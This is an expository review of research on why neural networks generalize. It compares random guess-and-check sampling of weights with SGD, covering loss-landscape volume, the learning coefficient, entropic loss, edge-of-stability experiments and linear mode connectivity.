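Networks don't label examples at random, but the number of guesses needed to fit them still grows quickly. Suppose a random network that fits all the examples so far has a 90% chance of getting the next one right. Each new example then multiplies the expected number of guesses by 1/0.9, so fitting 600 examples would take about 3 × 10²⁷ guesses, or 90 trillion years at a million guesses per second.

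In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used very small training sets, of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network fit the training images. LeNet can fit these images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so a perfect fit did not guarantee good generalization. Yet the guessed networks performed about as well as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models.

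This result depends on how the researchers matched the networks. Scaling up the weights can lower cross-entropy without changing any prediction, so the researchers normalized each layer's weights before computing the loss and compared only networks in the same range of normalized loss. Without this matching, SGD would have done much better, because most guessed networks had higher normalized losses.

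Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets, replacing guess and check with searches that change one weight at a time or look near the best solution found so far. Generalization was again similar to SGD's. But these searches don't sample solutions in proportion to volume, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

### A better starting point for SGD

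Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used each method to find 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they scaled the starting weights to the size of each layer, as is standard, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's hardly changed.

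The large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is low and its gradients are tiny. SGD then almost stops while some images are still close to the decision boundary. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer of this ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change any classification.

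Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. In this experiment, networks that generalize well must therefore make up a small part of the set with zero training error, and SGD reliably reaches that part.

SGD thus overrides a ranking based only on volume at zero training error. But the Bayesian ranking also depends on the loss, and SGD's networks had lower normalized losses than the guessed ones. Chiang and colleagues had found that guessed networks with lower normalized losses generalize better, so a sampler that matched SGD's losses might also match its accuracy. Peleg and Hein partly tested this by stopping SGD after one epoch, when its normalized losses were comparable to those from guess and check. SGD was still more accurate at the same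 normalized loss, which suggests its advantage doesn't come only from a lower loss.

To separate the optimizer's influence from the architecture's, one study varied the width and depth of three kinds of network. Wider networks generalized better under SGD but about equally well under guess and check, so the benefit of width came from SGD. With more layers, guess and check did worse, and SGD did worse or stayed the same. The study attributes the effect of depth to the architecture but doesn't claim that depth is harmful in general, since the training sets had at most 32 images.

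Mingard and colleagues had found a much closer match between SGD and random sampling. Peleg and Hein object that the earlier estimates rely on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau method

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* avoids the cost of guess and check by estimating the density of states, which is the number of networks at each level of accuracy. Its networks have binary weights, each either 1 or −1, so measuring volume reduces to counting. Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks that get A training examples and Q test examples right. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, estimates g with a random walk:

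1. Flip a few weights and compute the new counts, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the current estimate of g at the walk's position by a factor f > 1.
4. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f with √f and continue until f is almost 1.

If the proposed combination is 1,000 times as common as the current one, the walk accepts the move only once in 1,000 tries. This keeps it from spending nearly all its time among common networks, so it can also count rare ones. Among networks with no training errors, the test accuracy with the highest count is the one guess and check would most likely produce. The longest run took almost a billion steps per walker and about 27 days.

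The researchers compared this accuracy with that of gradient-trained networks, using three architectures and two ten-class datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They trained these networks with Adam, adapted to binary weights, on either the full dataset or small batches. The table shows the full-batch results for the simplest architecture.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random networks | Trained networks | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
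|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, and the density of networks became more concentrated around its peak. The paper uses this trend to reconcile the earlier results. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples. According to the paper, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets and found that the most common accuracy among low-loss networks often matched or exceeded SGD's.

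This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show the gap closing. At 600 examples, trained networks were still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points, and in four of the 12 comparisons the gap was wider than at 300. The trend also depends on the measure. The ratio of error rates under full-batch training was higher at 600 examples than at 30 for all three architectures on MNIST, but lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Since 600 images are only 1% of MNIST's training set, extending any trend to ordinary training requires a long extrapolation.

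Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume around minima on training sets of different sizes, and their results suggest how more data could help random sampling. With little data, minima that generalize well exist but have small volumes, so random sampling is unlikely to find them. Adding data makes their volumes larger relative to those of other minima. A network trained on all of MNIST also fits any small part of it, but so do many networks that generalize worse, and additional examples rule these out.

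### Width and depth in theory

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random sampling can fail where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinearity between them.

Suppose every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix is 1, and the training data include three of them. A learner biased toward rank-one matrices would set the fourth entry to 1, because the rows of such a matrix are multiples of each other. In a two-layer linear model with random weights, each entry of the product of the two weight matrices is a sum over the hidden units, so the four entries approach independent Gaussian variables as the width k grows. In that limit, keeping only the products that match the three known entries gives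 no information about the fourth.

Alexander and colleagues prove that, for linear, tanh and other activations that satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x), guess and check loses its advantage on new measurements over a single random draw that ignores the training data as the width k grows. If the weights are Gaussian, the advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent closely recovers the matrix in the two-layer linear case if the measurements are suitable and the starting weights are tiny. The tiny starting weights partly explain why gradient descent does better, since guess and check draws its weights at the ordinary scale.

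In the theorem's setting, solutions can rank differently by volume than by the learning coefficient λ, because λ describes the limit of zero tolerance, while the theorem fixes the tolerance and lets the width grow. Low-rank solutions in linear networks usually have a lower λ, so the solutions gradient descent favors may match the ranking by λ here even though they don't match the ranking by volume. Alexander and colleagues note that, for any given width, a strict enough tolerance might still let guess and check generalize well.

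Depth has the opposite effect in this model. A product of many random square matrices is close to rank one, because its largest singular value dominates the others more as the number of factors grows. If the true matrix also has rank one, the probability that guess and check fails to recover it shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. This theorem covers only linear networks whose weights are rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. It also doesn't show that depth helps in general, because the target is the kind of matrix that deep random products tend to be.

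Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. The effect of width varies across studies. Greater width makes random sampling worse in this model, but it had little effect in Peleg and Hein's networks and improved accuracy in the binary networks.

### Small explanations inside large networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a positive result for ReLU networks of width W and depth D with continuous weights. Their "dumbest" optimizer draws uniformly from all weight settings that fit the training data, with each weight between −M and M. If a much smaller network of width w and depth d also explains the data, the error rate on new examples is at most about

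wdWD / n,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here an error means missing the correct output by more than a small tolerance.

The proof compares the volume of large networks that imitate the small one with the volume of networks that fit the data by chance. An imitation contains a copy of the small network, and its extra neurons have strongly negative biases. Their ReLU outputs are zero, so the weights leaving them can take any value. If W = 100 and w = 5, 95% of the weights between two hidden layers are free in this way. The other weights only need to lie in small intervals, so the imitations have positive volume.

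About wWD weights in each network remain constrained. If each must lie within a fraction 1/q of its range, the imitations take up at least about q^(−wWD) of the total volume. A network with error rate t fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, or about e^(−tn). Among networks that fit all n examples, the imitations therefore take up much more volume than those with error rate t once tn is well above wWD log q. Since log q grows at most in proportion to d, apart from logarithmic factors, this gives the stated error rate.

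The free weights are a form of degeneracy, and degeneracy lowers λ. The argument therefore adds to the geometric account a concrete reason why large networks would favor simple functions. It also applies when the network has to fit some corrupted labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most roughly Wε. This guarantee is weak for wide networks, because at W = 100 the bound reaches 100% when only about 1% of the labels are wrong.

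The theorem gives only an upper limit on the errors of random networks, so gradient descent could still do better. The limit falls as the number of examples grows, so random sampling at a fixed width eventually generalizes well. But it rises with width, so the theorem guarantees nothing when the width grows and the dataset stays fixed. This is compatible with the failure that Alexander and colleagues found at large width, although their proof covers different activations. The imitations depend on ReLU neurons that can stay off across a range of weights, which linear and tanh neurons can't do.

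### Where the simplicity comes from

Random sampling can generalize well only if random networks tend to compute suitable functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined this tendency in untrained networks. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured how complex its output was, for example by how quickly it varied or how well it compressed.

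Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight scale. With tanh or sine units, greater depth or larger weights made the functions much more complex. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made simple functions more likely, and layer normalization removed the effect of weight scale. Width did not affect complexity. An untrained GPT-2 also tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences, and changing its activation function affected the sequences' complexity in similar ways.

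Teney and colleagues then built a network whose weights directly set the strengths of waves of different frequencies. With random weights, its output looked like noise. They report that guess and check still finds networks that generalize well when mean squared error replaces cross-entropy, but not when this architecture replaces an ordinary one. They therefore consider the phrase "loss landscapes" misleading and attribute the earlier success to how weights represent functions. This is compatible with the geometric account, because that representation helps determine the landscape. But it means that volume favors good generalization only if the architecture suits the task.

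The same bias toward simple functions can be harmful when the right answer is complicated. On three versions of a task based on remainders after division, a ReLU network fitted the training data perfectly but generalized only on the version that varied most slowly. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the signals entering each activation.

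These experiments trained networks with gradient descent, and the complexity of the random networks still helped predict the result. In an architecture that favors simple solutions, starting gradient descent from a complex function didn't lead to complex ones, which suggests that the architecture can outweigh the starting point. Teney and colleagues don't rule out that the optimizer has a separate influence, and they note that gradient descent can reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find.

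### Choosing how to sample the weights

Every sampling experiment also depends on a measure, which is a rule for how much each region of weight space counts. Even uniform sampling depends on the coordinates used. When points in a disc are picked uniformly by area, a quarter of them fall within half the radius of the center, but that fraction rises to half when the distance from the center and the angle are each picked uniformly. Teney and colleagues make the same comparison between coordinate systems to explain why expressing a network's weights in different coordinates changes which functions random sampling finds.

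The choice of distribution for the random weights sometimes matters little. Changing the scale of each layer's weights didn't affect guess and check in Peleg and Hein's ReLU classifiers, and Teney and colleagues obtained similar results from uniform, Gaussian and long-tailed distributions. But the scale strongly affects the functions that random tanh networks compute. For those networks, two reasonable distributions could give different rankings of the same solutions by volume.

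## Tests that hold the landscape fixed or restart training partway

Two training runs often differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why they reached different solutions. To isolate a cause, researchers have changed only the gradient noise, restarted runs from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), trained copies of a checkpoint on differently ordered data, and switched optimizers partway through.

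The table lists possible relations between training and a ranking of solutions by the learning coefficient λ, with the result that would favor each one. It assumes the solutions compared have equal loss.

| Intervention | Override | Tie-break | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the noise | training moves to a higher λ | training moves, but λ stays the same | noise confines training to a region, and training finds the lowest λ there |
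| Restart with a larger learning rate or smaller batch | the run settles at a higher λ | the run settles elsewhere at the same λ | the loss spikes, and the run finds the lowest λ under the new curvature limit |
| Train copies on different data orders | some copies reliably end at a higher λ than others | copies separate but have the same λ | late copies stay in one region and find its lowest λ |
| Switch optimizers at a solution | the new optimizer moves to a higher λ | it moves to another solution with the same λ | it leaves only if the solution is unstable for it, then finds the lowest λ among stable ones |

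Most of these experiments didn't measure λ. The clearest results come from models simple enough to calculate it.

### Changing only the gradient noise

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a linear network to reproduce its input. The network computes M₂M₁x, where M₁ = I + W₁ and M₂ = I + W₂. The identity matrix I comes from residual connections, so the network already reproduces its input when the weights W₁ and W₂ are zero. Each label is the input plus random noise with mean zero. For d independent inputs of variance 1, the population loss is

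L = ‖M₂M₁ − I‖² + the total variance of the noise,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The loss is lowest wherever M₂ is the inverse of M₁. The zero weights are one of infinitely many such solutions, and all of them compute the same function.

Arditi and colleagues kept the total noise variance fixed and changed how it was divided among directions. This leaves the population loss unchanged at every weight setting, yet SGD reached different weights. The singular values of M₁ all came close to 1 when the noise was equal in all directions, and close to the fourth roots of the noise variances when it was unequal. For two directions with variances 1.6 and 0.4, the predicted singular values are about 1.12 and 0.80.

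The explanation relies on the entropic loss, which approximates the combined effect of finite steps and random batches. One step of gradient descent on a loss J follows gradient flow on J + (η/4)‖∇J‖² more closely than gradient flow on J itself. Applying this correction to each batch and averaging gives

F = L + (η/4) E‖g_B‖²,

where g_B is the gradient on batch B. The second part is the entropic term. At a minimum of L, the full gradient is zero, but label noise keeps the batch gradients from vanishing. SGD therefore drifts along the set of minima toward places where the batch gradients are small. Full-batch gradient descent has no such drift.

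In a direction where M₁ has singular value s and the noise has variance v, the entropic term is proportional to

s² + v/s².

The s² term comes from the second layer's gradient, which grows with the signal that layer receives. The v/s² term comes from the first layer's gradient, because the error passes back through M₂, whose singular value is 1/s. The sum is lowest when s⁴ = v. In the example with variances 1.6 and 0.4, the entropic term is only about 5% lower at the predicted weights than at the zero weights. This difference is enough to determine the outcome because the population loss is constant along the set, although some of the experiments ran for up to two million steps.

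The result refutes the strong geometric claim for the population loss, since even someone who knew that loss everywhere couldn't predict the singular values. But the noise only selects among solutions with the same loss and the same λ. Near every solution, the d² entries of M₂M₁ respond independently to changes in the weights, so λ is d²/2 along the whole set. The noise changes how the function is divided between the two layers, but not the function they compute together.

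Arditi and colleagues then wrote each weight matrix as a product of two square matrices, W = PQ. The network can still compute the same functions, but training has a different outcome. The gradient for P is proportional to Q, and the gradient for Q to P, so when both are zero, every batch gradient vanishes and the entropic term reaches its minimum of zero. In runs that started from the same function and the same nonzero W₁ and W₂, the factored weights collapsed. With equal noise in all directions, the residual branches' combined output fell to about 0.002 of the input's size, compared with 0.91 without factoring. Networks with ReLU units behaved similarly.

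Factoring changes the landscape, but λ is still d²/2 at every solution, including the one with zero weights, so ranking solutions by λ can't explain the collapse. Ranking them by sharpness could, because the Hessian is zero at the zero-weight solution.

In the unfactored network, however, ranking minima by flatness wrongly predicts where SGD goes. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyzed deep linear networks with noisy labels, measuring sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. With unequal noise, SGD moves toward sharper minima even though flatter ones with the same loss exist. In the example with variances 1.6 and 0.4, the sum is about 7% higher at the weights SGD reaches than at the zero weights, and the gap can grow without limit as the noise becomes more uneven. When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch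 gradient descent partway through training, the drift toward sharper solutions stopped, which confirms that batch noise caused it. If the target matrix has full rank, λ is again the same at every minimum.

The structure of the noise also affects the limit on curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD using batches of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Adding random noise to the gradient, either uniformly or scaled separately for each weight, didn't keep the sharpness well below 2/η as SGD does. Randomly reweighting the training examples did keep it there and, like sampling real batches, changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient. Theories that add uniform noise to the gradient, such as Larsson's, may therefore be wrong about which regions SGD can occupy.

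### A region set by noise

*Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which SGD seems to restrict where training can go. In the initial model, each coefficient w is a product uv. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² at its starting value, but each step of SGD multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the batch loss with respect to w. As long as noise keeps g from vanishing and the steps aren't too large, u² − v² shrinks to zero, so SGD confines training to the lines where u and v have equal size. Near those lines, the volume of weights that produce a given w is proportional to 1/|w|, which favors coefficients close to zero.

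They then reversed the calculation to design a model whose coefficients would favor 1 and −1. The design is

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3).

Noise should push u toward zero, and on the line u = 0 the volume is concentrated around w = 1 and w = −1. In experiments, the learned coefficients showed the predicted preference without any penalty in the loss. Both the region and the ranking were calculated before training, so the prediction could have failed.

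It is less clear that volume caused the preference. At u = 0 and v = ±1, the derivatives of w with respect to u and v are both zero, so SGD stops there whatever the data. The coefficients might gather at these values because training gets stuck, even if volume has no influence. The volume calculation also assumes that w changes much faster than the quantity that noise drives to zero.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

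Restarting a run can reveal whether a limit on curvature is active. Beneventano (2026), in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, gives a procedure based on the earlier test that distinguishes curvature-driven from noise-driven oscillation. One run continues from a checkpoint with its old settings, and another continues from the same checkpoint with a slightly larger learning rate or smaller batch. A loss spike in only the second run indicates that the limit is active. This test complements the learning-rate cut, which loosens the limit.

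Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, applied this test to SGD with momentum μ. With large batches, batch sharpness leveled off near the full-batch limit, (2 + 2μ)/η. With small batches, it leveled off near 2(1 − μ)/η, so momentum lowered the limit instead of raising it.

One network was trained with batches of 16, a learning rate of 0.004 and momentum of 0.9, which gives a small-batch limit of 50. Training was then restarted from step 75,000 with either the momentum raised to 0.95, which lowers the limit to 25, or the learning rate raised to 0.0067, which lowers it to about 30. Both changes caused a spike, after which batch sharpness settled near the new limit. Under the full-batch formula, the higher momentum would have raised the limit slightly, from 950 to 975, and given no reason for a spike.

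Reducing the batch size also caused a spike. This is the cleanest of the three interventions because only the batches change, while the full training loss, weights, learning rate and momentum are the same just before and after. The shape of the full loss therefore can't determine by itself whether a point is stable.

A spike is evidence of an active limit, but it doesn't reveal how training chooses among the solutions that the limit allows. Two further results suggest that the choice depends on more than the limit:

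- Andreyev and Beneventano lowered the learning rate partway through a run. The sharpness rose again but settled below the level reached by a run that had used the lower rate from the start. The final settings were the same, so the earlier path must have mattered.
- Andreyev and colleagues compared SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum SGD at 0.001 and μ = 0.9. Both have the same small-batch limit and reached about the same sharpness, but their paths didn't coincide. Ordinary SGD runs also separate when their data orders differ, so one would need such runs as a baseline before crediting momentum with the difference.

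These tests used image classifiers no larger than ResNet18. No one has yet directly proved the small-batch limit for momentum in terms of batch sharpness.

### When copies stop diverging

Training copies of a checkpoint on different data orders shows how far into training chance can still affect the outcome. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights, with different data orders and random image changes. They then measured the error along the straight line between the finished networks and counted a pair as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

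When the copies started from the initial weights, only the smallest network, LeNet on MNIST, passed this test. For the larger networks, the error halfway along the line was about as high as for random guessing. Copies of these networks made somewhat later in training passed.

| Network | Dataset | When copies become connected, by test error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of the way through training |
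| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain their stability. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues gave copies of two CIFAR-10 networks a full training run from each checkpoint, with the learning-rate schedule reset. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 became stable later by training error than by test error, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable by training error at any checkpoint they tested.

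Later work found the same pattern. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), copies became connected after about five epochs. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found that even a tiny change to the weights early in training reliably sends otherwise identical runs apart, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports that copies that start from pretrained weights stay connected, and that large batches and small learning rates reduce the effect of data order. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test across the pre-training of a language model, so we don't know when in training such a model's eventual region of the landscape is determined.

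Early in training, the data order can therefore decide which region a network reaches, even when the optimizer, initial weights and dataset are fixed. If the regions have equal loss and equal λ, the data order only breaks a tie between them. If volume decides the outcome, copies of the network that reach different regions should still end at similarly low values of λ. Nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

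The point in training where copies stop diverging could also help define a restricted region of the landscape. Researchers could identify the region using one set of copies, then use new copies to test whether training finds the lowest λ inside it. A connection between copies isn't enough to show that it does, because connected networks can still differ in both function and λ.

### Switching optimizers at a solution

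An optimizer may not stay at a solution that another optimizer reached. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment on a corrupted version of Fashion-MNIST that switched from full-batch gradient descent to SGD when training was nearly finished. The run then left the minimum it had been approaching and converged to another with slightly lower test error.

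A difference in stability can explain this. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that a minimum can be linearly stable for SGD only if the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For gradient descent, only the largest eigenvalue has to meet that limit. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, so the limit is 20, and the Hessian at a minimum has ten eigenvalues equal to 5 and the rest equal to zero. The minimum is stable for gradient descent because the largest eigenvalue is only 5, but it is not stable for SGD because the eigenvalues sum to 50.

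This result supports the view that SGD restricts training to fewer minima than gradient descent does. It leaves open whether SGD then settled in the highest-ranked of those minima. When Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent instead, the linear network stopped drifting, as expected if its current solution was stable under both methods.

Experiments that switch from Adam to another optimizer have mostly done so before training reached a solution. *Improving Generalization Performance by Switching from Adam to SGD* (2017) trained a DenseNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and switched to SGD after 10, 40 or 80 epochs. An early switch gave about the same test accuracy as using SGD throughout, but a late switch fell short of it by about as much as Adam did. Adam may have led the network into a region that SGD couldn't easily leave, or SGD may have had too little time left.

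The effect of the first optimizer doesn't always last. *How Does Adaptive Optimization Impact Local Neural Network Geometry?* (2022) trained a translation model with SGD and then switched to Adam. The model eventually matched one trained with Adam throughout, both in loss and in how evenly its curvature was spread across the weights. Two models can match on these measures and still compute different functions.

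A decisive version of the test would start each optimizer from two solutions with equal loss and known λ. Such results seem to be missing for Adam and Muon. The test also needs label noise or another source of nonzero gradients. If every example has zero loss, every gradient is zero, and an optimizer may stay put for that reason alone. One could, for example, compare SGD and spectral descent on the network with seven inputs and seven outputs, where SGD learned the shared structure and spectral descent memorized the training pairs. If spectral descent left the shared structure for a solution with equal loss and higher λ, that would be strong evidence of an override.

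### A prediction that could fail

No result can count against a ranking or a region chosen after the outcome is known. The second term of the entropic loss depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the noise, so a defender of the geometric account who calls this loss the "real" landscape is already including the training procedure.

The entropic loss makes testable predictions. It correctly predicted the fourth-root pattern and, for deeper networks, that uneven noise would affect only the first and last layers' singular values. Arditi and colleagues found larger errors when the inputs were also uneven and their main directions were at 45° to those of the noise, and these errors remained at smaller learning rates. They don't yet know when minimizing the entropic loss correctly predicts where SGD goes.

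Defenders of a geometric account must also make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They would need to fix the region and the measure in advance, including the sampler settings if the measure is λ. They would also need to name at least two solutions in that region with clearly different ranks, and with losses close enough that the difference in rank outweighs any difference in loss. Finally, they would have to predict how often new runs should end at each kind of solution.

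The prediction, made before the new runs, is that most of them will reach the higher-ranked kind of solution, and that changing the optimizer will alter this only if it moves that solution outside the permitted region. The prediction fails if runs reliably reach the lower-ranked kind while the higher-ranked one remains inside the region, because training would then have determined the outcome despite the ranking.
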